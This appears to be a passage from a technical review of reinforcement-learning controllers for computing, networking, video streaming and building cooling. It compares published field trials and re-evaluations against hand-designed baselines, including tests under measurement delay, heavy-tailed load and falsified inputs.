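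When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order of the layouts, so that training began with parallel parking, all three agents later reached lower success rates on the other layouts than when they learned each one alone. This is consistent with a loss of plasticity, but the researchers describe it as a bias left by the first task and did not examine the networks for a cause.

A controller may also fail to adapt because it has stopped exploring, as the single network did in the request-duplication study. This can look like loss of plasticity, but it needs a different remedy, because more exploration does not revive inactive neurons. Starting a new policy for each workload avoids both problems, but the controller must then learn each workload from scratch. None of these experiments measured plasticity in a resource allocation controller, so it is unclear how serious its loss is in such controllers.

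### Staying within limits as conditions change

An operator's latency limit usually stays the same when traffic changes, but a controller may start exceeding it. Coursey and colleagues studied this kind of failure with simulated robots and eight learning algorithms. One robot had to run as fast as possible within a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs. They measured forgetting as the reward lost on returning to an earlier condition, divided by the range of rewards.

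| Algorithm | Reward | Forgetting | Cost of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

Constrained policy optimisation, which builds the limit into each update, greatly reduced violations but showed the most forgetting. Safe EWC, which Coursey and colleagues developed, combines EWC with a penalty for violations in the reward. It had fewer violations and less forgetting than the other three, but it earned about a fifth less reward than PPO.

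The compromise was much worse for a robot arm that had to do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. Safe EWC completed 14% of its tasks, compared with 89% for PPO. Constrained policy optimisation completed 85%, but its violations jumped when the task changed, even though the rule about the mug did not. They jumped again when the robot returned to a task it had already practised. If allocation controllers behave the same way, an operator should expect most violations just after a change in demand, and an average over a long test could hide them. The algorithms were also given the time at which each task began, whereas an operator's controller would have to detect changes in demand.

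### Several learners on one network

Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, trained Aurora on a simulated data centre network where two senders each sent one flow, or stream of data. The flows never settled into a stable division of the link. Each flow kept changing the conditions that the other was learning from, and neither could observe the other's rate.

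They then compared learned and hand-designed controllers with many more flows. The table gives the share of the link's capacity in use, and "loss" marks tests with long periods of packet loss.

| Controller | 128 flows | 1,024 flows | 4,096 flows | 8,192 flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (learned) | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| PPO (learned) | 1% | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| REINFORCE (learned) | 51% | 74% | 53% | Loss |
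| ADPG (learned) | 92% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| DCQCN (hand-designed) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| HPCC (hand-designed) | 83% | 59% | Loss | Loss |
| SWIFT (hand-designed) | 97% | 89% | 88% | Loss |

Tessler and colleagues trained their method, ADPG, with at most eight flows, so its results at 8,192 flows show that a learned controller can cope with a very large shift in conditions. Two of the three hand-designed controllers could not cope with that many flows. But ADPG divided the link unevenly at that scale, with the slowest flow getting 29% of the fastest flow's rate, compared with 64% under DCQCN.

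Part of ADPG's design is a reward that gives all flows the same target:

r = −(target − (RTT ÷ base RTT) · √rate)²

where RTT is the current round-trip time, base RTT is its value on an empty network, and rate is the flow's share of the maximum sending rate. Flows that share a bottleneck see roughly the same increase in delay. Suppose the target is 1 and queuing has doubled the round-trip time. Each flow then does best at a rate of (1/2)², or a quarter of the link, so four flows fill it exactly and share it equally.

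PPO failed to learn with the same reward, so the reward alone does not explain ADPG's success. Tessler and colleagues also blame the random actions that PPO and REINFORCE try while learning, because each flow's random actions disturb the other flows. ADPG always takes the same action in the same state and uses the reward formula to calculate how that action should change. Two flows controlled by ADPG quickly settled close to equal shares.

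The comparison puts Aurora at a disadvantage because its original training used a single flow on simulated internet links. The data centre tests changed the type of network, the number of flows and the presence of other learners together. Tessler and colleagues did not separate these effects, as they could have by, for example, training one Aurora flow beside a sender with a fixed policy. Aurora failed with just two flows, so a large number of flows cannot be the only cause. But the tests do not show how much of the instability came from the other flow's learning and how much from Aurora's reward or its limited information about the network.

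## Field trials and deployments

The best evidence on learned controllers outside the simulator comes from video streaming, where a website can randomly assign viewers to controllers and compare the results.

### A randomised trial with television viewers

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, reported a trial on Puffer, a free website they built to stream six American television channels live. The site randomly assigned each session to one of five bitrate controllers, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main trial lasted about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video.

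| Controller | How it chooses a bitrate | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Planner with a learned predictor | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC-HM | Planner with a simple predictor | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| BBA | Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Cautious planner with a simple predictor | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

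Pensieve stalled slightly less than the buffer rule, but the margin of error on each stall figure was 13% to 21% of its value, so the difference could be chance. Picture quality was measured by *SSIM*, the structural similarity index, which compares each compressed picture with the original. Pensieve scored 0.30 dB lower, which means about 7% more distortion on the usual scale. It therefore did not clearly beat a much simpler rule. A careless set-up is unlikely to explain this, because the Puffer team took advice from Pensieve's developers, trained six versions and used the best.

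Fugu, the team's own design, beat the buffer rule on all three measures. Like MPC-HM, it uses model predictive control to choose bitrates for the next five chunks. MPC-HM bases its predictions on an average of the last five download speeds, while Fugu uses a neural network that estimates the probability of each range of download times for a chunk of a given size. The network learns from download times that Puffer records, so the team can check each prediction against the actual time. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the network only predicts download times and the planner chooses the bitrates.

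The probabilities matter because long delays are rare but harmful. Suppose the player has 4 seconds of video buffered, and the next chunk has a 95% chance of arriving in 2 seconds and a 5% chance of taking 8. The most likely time alone implies no stall, but the full distribution gives an expected stall of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 seconds. Fugu's planner deducts 100 points for each second of stalling, so the expected penalty is 20 points, more than the roughly 17 points that a typical chunk earns for picture quality. A smaller chunk would be the better choice. When Yan and colleagues tested a version that predicted a single time, it stalled five times as much as the normal one.

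Viewers assigned to Fugu also stayed 5–9% longer on average, although the difference came entirely from sessions of more than three hours. *Learning in situ*, a preprint by Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), had estimated the increase at 10–20% from about two thirds as much video. The team also corrected bugs in its analysis tools before the final version, so chance may not be the only reason the estimate fell.

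### Why Pensieve lost its advantage

When Yan and colleagues tested the same controllers in an emulator like the one used in Pensieve's original evaluation, Pensieve stalled the least. They proposed several reasons why this result did not hold for real viewers.

Stalling is *heavy-tailed*, meaning a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. A controller can therefore do well on nearly all its training traces and still learn little about the conditions that determine its score.

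The emulator also differed from real networks. It replays recorded download speeds, but real connections have changing delays and competing traffic, and the measured speed depends partly on the size of the chunk. To test the effect, Yan and colleagues trained a copy of Fugu in the emulator and tried it with real viewers. It did far worse than every other controller, including the Fugu trained on live data. Because the two versions shared the same design, this is strong evidence that the emulator was a poor training environment.

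They then retrained Pensieve in simulation on traces from Puffer's viewers. In a month-long trial, the new version did better than the original but significantly worse than the buffer rule. Unrepresentative traces therefore explain only part of Pensieve's poor performance. The retrained version had still learned from replayed speeds, with the same omissions.

The remaining explanation is a misspecified reward, but it can be at most a partial one. Pensieve's reward was based on bitrate, while the trial measured picture quality, and extra bits do not always improve the picture. A still studio scene can look good at a bitrate that would blur a football match. The other four controllers used the SSIM of each available version of a chunk, which Pensieve did not have. However, the buffer rule also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve, which the difference in objectives does not explain.

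### How much viewing a trial needs

Yan and colleagues found that even with a year of video per controller, a 20% difference in stalling would be too small to distinguish from chance. Only 4% of streams had any stalls, and at Pensieve's rate, a year of viewing contains about 15 hours of stalling. Ten viewers with 20 minutes of stalls each would account for more than a fifth of that, and viewers are assigned to controllers at random.

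The margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. It was 13% to 21% with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, so it would be about 21% to 33% with one year. Yan and colleagues estimated that reliably detecting a 15% difference takes about two years of video. By the same rule, detecting a 5% difference would take about 18 years, and a 1% difference about 450 years.

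Earlier studies reported gains of 3% to 25%, based on recorded traces or on live tests lasting hours or days. Such short live tests can hardly detect gains of this size, so a favourable result may be luck. Replaying traces removes most of the noise, because every controller faces the same conditions. But the result then depends on which traces the researchers chose, and repeating the test does not reduce the error from that choice.

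The noise also makes it hard to train a controller on live traffic. If detecting a 15% difference between two complete controllers takes years of video, detecting the effect of changing a single action will take even more. Designers therefore have a strong reason to train in simulators, despite what simulators leave out.

### A small gain at Facebook

Large companies have enough traffic to detect much smaller effects. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared a controller similar to Pensieve with the hand-tuned rule Facebook already used on its website. In a week-long test with more than 30 million sessions, the learned controller raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, it raised bitrate by 5.9% and reduced stalls by 2.4%.

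The increase in bitrate was consistent throughout the week. The overall reduction in stalls is much less certain, and Yan and colleagues regard it as within the noise. If Facebook's traffic were as variable as Puffer's, detecting a 0.4% change would take about 2,800 years of video, or an average of nearly 50 minutes for each of the 30 million sessions. The test also measured bitrate instead of picture quality, so it does not address the Puffer study's objection to Pensieve's reward. Watch time rose by 0.2%, however, which suggests that viewers benefited slightly.

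What Facebook deployed was not a neural network. Mao and colleagues noticed that the trained network's decisions were close to linear, and replaced it with

target bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × buffer level + c

The player then picked the highest available bitrate below the target. In simulation, this simplification increased average stalling by 0.8% and 95th-percentile stalling by 8.9%. Mao and colleagues accepted the loss because engineers could understand and check the formula. They could not get the same result by training a linear rule directly with reinforcement learning, because that rule did worse than Facebook's existing one.

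Mao and colleagues also used an outer search to set the reward weights, retraining the controller with different weights to find those that gave the highest video quality without increasing stall time by more than 5%. This let them state their requirement as a limit relative to the existing rule. They add that, for a simple rule with the same few inputs, using such a search to tune the rule itself is more practical than reinforcement learning. Their test is good evidence that learning can improve on a tuned production rule, but the advantage of deep reinforcement learning over simpler tuning remains unclear.

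### A learned controller that won on Puffer

Stronger evidence for reinforcement learning came from Puffer itself. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, argued that controllers learn too little about difficult connections because their training data contain so few of them. Their method, Plume, sorts the training traces into groups with similar features, such as average speed and variability, and then samples each group with a weight of

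W = 1 ÷ (the group's share of all traces)

If 5% of traces come from slow connections and the rest from fast ones, ordinary sampling picks a slow trace 5% of the time, and Plume's weights raise that to 50%.

Patel and colleagues used this method to train Gelato, a new bitrate controller, in simulation. Gelato ran on Puffer with live viewers from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison covering 58.9 years of video. It spent 81% less time stalled than the buffer rule, 78% less than a February 2019 version of Fugu, and 75% less than a conventional controller that other researchers had tuned with CausalSim, a simulation method. These differences are far too large to be the kind of noise that obscured the earlier comparison. Gelato's picture quality was also 0.12 to 0.28 dB higher than that of the other three controllers, but it varied more than Fugu's, by 0.77 dB compared with 0.53 dB.

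Gelato addressed several of the weaknesses Yan and colleagues had identified in Pensieve. Its reward used SSIM, its traces came from Puffer, and its inputs included the size and quality of every version of the next five chunks. Patel and colleagues changed these features together, so the field trial cannot separate their effects. The trial did isolate the effect of Plume, because it also included a version of Gelato trained with ordinary sampling. That version stalled 45% less than the CausalSim-tuned controller, and adding Plume more than halved the remaining stalling.

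The result undermines the idea that controllers trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator cannot work on the real internet. It is also encouraging about changing workloads, because Gelato was trained on traces from April and May 2021, at least 16 months before the trial began. Yan and colleagues had similarly found that versions of Fugu trained up to 11 months earlier did as well as one retrained every day.

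Fugu's performance may have declined over a longer period. In 2019, it stalled 32% less than the buffer rule, but the figures from Gelato's trial imply that the old version stalled only about 14% less. Changes in Puffer's audience or ordinary noise could also explain the smaller difference. All of these results come from one server streaming to viewers in one country, so they are weak evidence of how a controller would perform if moved to a different network.

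### Cooling two buildings

A cooling plant has to divide its load among chillers, cooling towers and pumps, and running one of them harder may let another use less power. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials of a controller from DeepMind and Google at two sites, a university and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The baseline was a rule-based controller from Trane, which supplies building management systems. Engineers tuned the rules before the trial, which made the baseline harder to beat.

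The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and discarded the first two hours after each handover. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when equipment runs near its maximum and leaves little to optimise. Both trials took place between seasons, so savings over a whole summer might be smaller.

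Every five minutes, the controller goes through these steps:

1. It generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all 59 limits on its actions.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 readings that must stay within limits, such as water temperature.
3. It discards any combination that might break one of these limits.
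4. It usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. About one time in twenty, it tries a promising combination that the networks are less sure about.

For an upper limit u, a combination passes step 3 only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread of the ten networks' predictions, and α is 1. If the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.5°F on average with a spread of 0.7, the controller rejects the combination because the sum is 45.2.

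The limits on actions always hold, but the limits on readings hold only if the predictions are right. The building's own system therefore checked every action and could change it. Control returned to Trane's rules if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no valid action. Staff could also switch off the learned controller at any time, and a person had to switch it back on. During the trial, the learned controller stayed within the limits about as often as Trane's rules did.

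Luo and colleagues used limits because they found it very hard to get facility managers to say how large a penalty each violation deserved. The limits were also difficult to write. Some conflicted, which left the controller with no valid action, and others were so strict that Trane's rules broke them too. The team had to revise the limits during the trial.

The plant also changed during the work. Dirt and mineral scale gradually reduce a chiller's efficiency until someone cleans it, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. The controller retrained every day and learned to correct for some sensor errors. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so the controller set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F. Such a correction becomes an error as soon as someone fixes the sensor, and the error lasts until the controller has learned from enough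 new data.

A handwritten rule decided how many chillers to run, and the trials were too short to test which safeguards mattered, so the savings do not show that a neural network could safely run a plant alone. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, classes the work as two live experiments rather than a lasting, widespread deployment. Luo and colleagues based their algorithm on one that already controlled cooling in Google's data centres, but Rawat does not count that earlier system as confirmed reinforcement learning. The boundary of reinforcement learning is unclear here because the controller in the building trials predicts short-term results and then searches for the best action, so it is more like Fugu than Pensieve.

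### Why Google chose a readable rule

Google faced a choice between deep reinforcement learning and a simpler rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A poor assignment can leave a machine with free memory but no free processors, so that it cannot accept more jobs. To reduce this waste, Google used AlphaEvolve, an AI system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. The score came from a simulator that replayed past workloads. The resulting rule gives each suitable machine a score of

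−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg picks the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, c is still 0.5 but m is 0.1, and the score is −5.8. The rule ranks the first machine higher because the job would take the same share of its free processors and free memory. On the second, the job would take half the free processors and leave 36 gigabytes of memory that later jobs might not be able to use.

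The rule beat Google's existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used, so Google deployed it across its data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results.

Google chose this rule over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google gave no figures for the deep reinforcement learning alternative with this explanation, so the size of the performance gap is unknown. An engineer can see from the formula how the rule will treat an unusual job. The rule also ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but cannot make Borg place a job on a machine unable to run it.

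A readable rule can still have the wrong objective. AlphaEvolve optimised a simulated score, which is a proxy just as a reward is, and measurements after the rollout confirmed the benefit. Still, the choice shows that deep reinforcement learning now has to compete with automatic searches for short programs as well as with hand-written rules. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes similar uses, including rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache.

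### Missing reports of attacks

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attack on a learned resource allocator in live use. The failures on record are ordinary. In the cooling trials, for example, sensors got stuck or gave impossible readings, conflicting limits left the controller without a valid action, and control sometimes went back to Trane's rules.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that these controllers are secure, partly because there are few to attack. Khilji and colleagues argue that learned orchestration of cloud services has not reached production. If ten learned controllers had each run for a year with no reported attacks, and every attack would have become public, the result would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with about one controller in four being attacked each year.

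Many attacks might never become public. An operator may mistake an attack for a faulty sensor or ordinary congestion, and companies have little reason to disclose the attacks they do recognise. The systems in these trials were also difficult targets, because Facebook used a linear formula and the cooling controller had hard limits and a fallback policy.

The absence of reported attacks suggests that attacks on learned allocators are not yet both frequent and highly destructive, since a series of large outages would be hard to hide. None of the field trials tested how a controller performs under attack. An operator could test this by falsifying some of its own measurements during a randomised trial and giving the same false data to the learned controller and the baseline.

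## Re-evaluations against the controllers operators use

In cloud computing, most of the evidence comes from simulators rather than live trials, and a published gain may depend on which rule the researchers chose for comparison. Khilji and colleagues reran three well-known learned controllers against several baselines. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared six trained algorithms with a Kubernetes-style rule.

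### Nine predictions about three controllers

Khilji and colleagues tested DeepRM, Decima and the Rossi autoscaler under three disturbances. They delayed the measurements, by ten seconds for Rossi. They made the work heavy-tailed, so that a few very large jobs or requests accounted for much of the load. They also slightly falsified the learned policy's inputs, using the gradient sign method on the two neural networks, DeepRM and Decima, and shifting the utilisation level fed to Rossi's table. Delay and heavy tails affected both the learned controller and its baseline, but in the third test only the learned controller received false inputs.

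Before running any disturbed test, the researchers wrote down a prediction, a baseline, a measure and a statistical test for each of the nine combinations. They predicted that the learned controller would do worse than its baseline in all nine. Each test used 30 pairs of runs in which both controllers faced the same conditions, and they corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the baseline's score minus the learned controller's. Lower scores are better on all three measures, so a positive difference favours the learned controller.

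| Controller and measure | No disturbance | Delay | Heavy-tailed work | False inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, average slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi, cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, average completion time | 3.0% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held both concern Rossi, which was already behind its baseline before any disturbance.

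The score shows only which controller finished ahead, which doesn't prove that learned controllers are robust. A learned controller's lead can shrink under disturbance and still be enough to win, or it can grow because the baseline breaks down. DeepRM's lead grew under delay partly because its baseline, the packing rule Tetris\*, often chose a job that was no longer available by the time the delayed choice took effect. The test then made Tetris\* do nothing, which happened in 68.6% of the disturbed steps. When Khilji and colleagues let Tetris\* schedule the first job that fitted instead, DeepRM's lead shrank by 63%, to about 72. That is still three times its undisturbed lead, so delay still widened the lead, but most of the lead first measured under delay came from the design of the test.

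Decima's result for heavy-tailed work is weak for a different reason. Decima won only 16 of the 30 pairs, and a few extreme runs produced most of the average difference.

### How late readings make a threshold rule oscillate

Rossi led by 965 under delay because a simple threshold rule that ships with the simulator collapsed. Suppose demand equals the full capacity of three replicas, so four replicas run at 75% utilisation and five at 60%. A rule adds one replica per second when measured utilisation is above 70% and removes one when it is below 50%, keeping the total between one and ten. With up-to-date readings, it would go from four replicas to five and stop.

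When readings are ten seconds old, they still show 75% after the rule adds the fifth replica, so it keeps adding replicas until it has ten. Once the readings show the surplus, the rule starts removing replicas. The delay makes it remove too many, leaving one replica with three times the demand it can serve. The shortage also shows up late, and the cycle repeats. In the simulator, the bundled controller swung between its limits in the same way, and load repeatedly spiked to about three times capacity.

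The standard autoscaler has features that prevent this. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it checks utilisation every 15 seconds by default and, before removing replicas, uses the highest recommendation from the past five minutes. In the example, with a target of 50%, it would calculate ⌈4 × 75 ÷ 50⌉ = 6 replicas and scale directly to that number. By the next check, even a ten-second-old reading would reflect the added replicas.

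Khilji and colleagues built a controller to this specification and repeated the Rossi tests. Positive numbers again favour Rossi.

| Condition | Against the bundled rule | Against the Kubernetes-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Delay of ten seconds | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed work | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| False inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

Rossi's lead under delay shrank by a factor of about 42, and the Kubernetes-style rule had a lower cost-function value in the other three conditions. The comparison used Rossi's cost function, which is used to train the learned policy but not the rule.

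In the two columns, the Kubernetes-style rule, which includes stabilisation, cost about 54 units more than the bundled rule in the three conditions without delay and 942 units less with delay. On these figures, stabilisation lowers the overall cost if readings are late more than about 5% of the time.

Khilji and colleagues treat the large lead as an artefact of the baseline. It mostly is, but their results also contain some real evidence in Rossi's favour. The Kubernetes-style rule went from 31.6 units ahead to 23.0 behind, so the delay worsened its result by about 55 units more than the learned controller's. Heavy-tailed work had the opposite effect, shifting the comparison about 21 units against Rossi.

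Rossi and colleagues never claimed the 965 figure in their paper. They compared their policies with static deployments and other learned variants, and did not report results for the bundled rule. The drop from 965 to 23 therefore shows how misleading a convenient baseline can be, not that the original paper exaggerated.

### Settings that reverse the result

The Kubernetes-style rule has settings of its own. Khilji and colleagues tried four utilisation targets, each with and without the five-minute window. Under delay, Rossi won with three of the eight combinations:

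- by 62 units at a 40% target with the window
- by 23 units at a 50% target with the window
- by 12 units at a 40% target without it

The rule beat the learned controller with the other five combinations, including every one with a target of 60% or 70%. An operator using either target would have seen no advantage from the learned controller in any condition. The documentation's example uses 60%.

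Whether the learned controller keeps learning matters even more. When Khilji and colleagues froze Rossi's table, its cost without any disturbance rose from 204.1 to 608.9, and under delay the bundled rule went from 965.1 units behind to 233.7 ahead. Because freezing had already about tripled the controller's cost before any delay, the reversal is little evidence about delay itself. They based their conclusions on the learning version, which reproduced the published results to within 0.4%. That is fair to the design, but an operator who forbids exploration on a live service would get something closer to the frozen version.

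Whether Decima outperformed its baseline depended on the size of the delay. Decima won all 30 pairs at the main delay setting but lost 24 of the 30 at a quarter of that setting. Khilji and colleagues looked for a rounding error in how they generated the delays and found none. They had committed in advance to reporting any such reversal, and they no longer claim that Decima tolerates delay in general. Testing only one of the two delays could have produced strong statistical support for either controller, depending on which delay was chosen.

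### Changed decisions without changed outcomes

The false inputs changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of the states checked, but its lead over Tetris\* fell only from 24.5 to 23.6, well within the margin of error. They also had little effect on the overall result for the other two controllers, although they changed Rossi's decisions on 20.9% of steps and lowered the probability of Decima's chosen action from 0.341 to 0.279.

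DeepRM may withstand the attack because many of its actions are nearly equivalent, so a wrong choice rarely does harm. To test this, Khilji and colleagues retrained it with only three job slots visible instead of ten. If the explanation were right, the attack should have done more damage, but they detected no increase. With one slot, DeepRM did not learn to schedule competently, so that version could not test the explanation. The cause of DeepRM's resistance is still unknown.

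The choice of attack may partly explain this result. The gradient sign method does not select the replacement action that does the most damage over time. A harder test would use an attacker trained to worsen DeepRM's long-run slowdown, much as some attackers in the traffic and radio studies were trained against their targets. When the false inputs were four times as large, DeepRM also entered a run that never finished. Khilji and colleagues left that point out of their main analysis because it was outside the range they considered realistic.

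### What happened to Decima's 21%

In the original paper, Mao and colleagues reported that Decima cut average job completion time by 21% compared with the best hand-designed rule, on a real cluster of 25 worker machines. That rule gives job i the following share of the executors, the processes that do the work:

Tᵢ^α ÷ Σ Tⱼ^α

where T is a job's total work and α is a number that the researchers tuned separately for each experiment. The best value was usually about −1. With two jobs of 10 and 40 units of work, it gives the small job 80% of the executors and the large one 20%. When jobs arrived continuously instead of in batches, Decima's advantage was 29%.

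Khilji and colleagues trained Decima from its released code and found a 3.0% advantage, but they measured it in a simulator and against a different rule. The instructions in *Simulator part of Decima (SIGCOMM '19)*, the public code release, compare the learned policy only with the dynamic\_partition scheduler. The release does not include the tuned rule or the real-cluster set-up, so it is not enough on its own to check the 21% advantage.

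At every decision, dynamic\_partition divides the number of executors by the number of unfinished jobs and uses the result as each job's limit (*heuristic_agent.py*), although Khilji and colleagues describe it as a static scheduler that never reallocates. With 50 executors, the limit rises from 10 to 13 when one of five unfinished jobs ends. The code's comment about static partitioning is in *spark_agent.py*, which contains the first-come-first-served baseline.

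Dynamic\_partition is therefore close to equal sharing, which makes the 3.0% harder to explain. Mao and colleagues found that the tuned rule beat equal sharing by 11% on batches of jobs. Decima beat the tuned rule by 21%, so its implied advantage over equal sharing is about 30%. The workloads differ, and the quality of the training may too, but the gap between the two results is wider than 3% against 21%.

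Khilji and colleagues added a scheduler that favours the job with the least remaining work, to check whether a better baseline would beat Decima. Decima won in all four conditions. They call the new scheduler stronger, but their results suggest it was much slower than dynamic\_partition. In the test with false inputs, which didn't affect either baseline, Decima led dynamic\_partition by about 2,000 units and the new scheduler by about 150,000. On Mao and colleagues' cluster, a shortest-job-first rule similarly lost to equal sharing, because it gave every executor to one job, including more than the job could use efficiently. An operator therefore can't tell from Decima's win over the added scheduler how Decima compares with a well-tuned rule.

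*Carbon- and Precedence-Aware Scheduling for Data Processing Clusters* (2025) trained Decima for twice as long as Khilji and colleagues did and compared it with a tuned weighted-sharing rule in the same simulator. The two tied, with average completion times of 65.4% of the first-come-first-served figure for Decima and 65.2% for the rule. The rule's weights were tuned to the test jobs, which an operator could not do for unknown jobs. Mao and colleagues had also tuned their version of the rule to the test jobs, and Decima still beat it.

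The same researchers also ran Decima on a real cluster with 100 executors, where it cut completion time by 14.8% compared with the default behaviour of Spark and Kubernetes. That is less than half its 34.6% advantage over the simulator's default, and nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of default. The simulated default lets one job take as many executors as it has tasks, which blocks other jobs. On the real cluster, they had capped each job at 25 executors to avoid a fault that made Spark hang. In a test with 50 jobs, the capped default took 22.1% less time than the simulated, uncapped one. If Decima takes 65.4% of the uncapped default's time, it should take about 84% of the capped default's, which is close to the 85.2% measured on the real cluster.

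Decima outperformed a default configuration in an independent test on real machines. The independent simulation did not reproduce its advantage over a tuned rule, and neither re-evaluation compared the two on a real cluster.

### Six algorithms against one calibrated rule

Zhang and colleagues built RLScale-Bench, a simulated Kubernetes service with between one and ten replicas. Every 15 seconds, a learned controller sees CPU use, memory use, request rate, latency, error rate and the number of replicas. It can then add or remove up to two replicas. The reward before rescaling is

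r = −(0.01 × replicas + 1 × [latency or error limit missed])

They trained six algorithms, with five random seeds each, on a request rate that drifted randomly. They then tested the trained policies on that workload and five others: constant, periodic, steadily rising, bursty, and a sudden threefold surge called "flash". The baseline was the Kubernetes formula with a CPU target of 70%.

The rule was the cheapest viable controller on all six workloads. On the constant, periodic and rising workloads, neither the rule nor PPO violated any limits, but PPO cost 18% to 41% more. Results on the other three were more mixed. The table gives average violations, and cost on bursty traffic relative to the rule.

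| Controller | Cost on bursty traffic | Violations, bursty | Violations, wandering | Violations, flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes-style rule | 1.00 | 30.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| PPO | 1.24 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 19.1 |
| DQN | 1.16 | 17.4 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| A2C | 1.52 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 23.3 |
| SAC | 1.48 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 18.9 |

On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule at 24% higher cost. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning helps when traffic is unpredictable and violations are expensive. They extend this conclusion to the flash workload, although the rule averaged fewer violations there than every learned controller. Results on that workload varied so much between seeds that the differences may be due to chance.

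The claim about cost also needs care, because the reward weighs one violation as much as running 100 extra replicas for one step, so training penalized the learned controllers only lightly for extra cost. A fairer test would compare violations at equal cost. Lowering the rule's target from 70% to about 56% would make it run roughly a quarter more replicas, about as many as PPO used on bursty traffic. Without that test, it is unclear whether PPO anticipated the bursts or simply kept more spare capacity.

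As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the baseline also lacks the real autoscaler's 10% tolerance and five-minute window. The real autoscaler would keep its extra replicas for five minutes after each burst, which would raise its cost but might well prevent violations in the next burst. However, the baseline can move to any number of replicas at once, while the learned controllers can change by only two per step.

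### Two algorithms that failed to learn

DDPG had a lower resource cost than the rule on every workload because it learned to run a single replica with every seed. It also had by far the most violations of any controller on five of the six workloads. The policy scored badly on the proxy reward too, so this was a failure to learn rather than reward hacking. Nine extra replicas would lower the reward by 0.09 per step, while a violation lowers it by 1, so a competent learner would have added them.

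TD3's failure is more confusing because its averages don't match the behavior of any of its five seeds. Three seeds apparently ran one replica all the time, and the other two ran ten. TD3's average violations are almost exactly 60% of DDPG's on every workload, and its costs fit the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between continuous outputs and discrete actions. DDPG and TD3 produce a number between −1 and 1, which the software sorts into five bins, one for each permitted change in replicas. Changing the number within a bin has no effect, so the algorithm gets no signal about which way to move it. The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because SAC used the same bins and had the fewest violations on bursty traffic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAC's built-in incentive to explore helped it.

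Each algorithm also trained on only 50,000 decisions, less than nine days of simulated operation. The request-duplication controller of Hamadanian and colleagues needed more than ten times as many to learn one workload. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DDPG and TD3 may have been undertrained, and longer training might also lower the costs of PPO and the others. Their results are therefore better evidence of how these algorithms perform after short training than of the best that learning could achieve.

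### How much the change of workload mattered

Every policy was trained on the wandering workload, so the other five tests measure performance under distribution shift. PPO coped with constant, periodic and rising traffic but violated limits on bursty and flash traffic, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a failure to generalise. However, PPO had almost as many violations on the wandering workload (12.6) as on bursty traffic (13.7).

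A direct measure of the shift would compare this PPO controller with one trained on bursty traffic, as Rotman and colleagues did with video controllers, but Zhang and colleagues did not train one. Some workloads may be harder for any controller. The rule, which has no training data to overfit, also went from no violations on constant traffic to 30.0 on bursty traffic.

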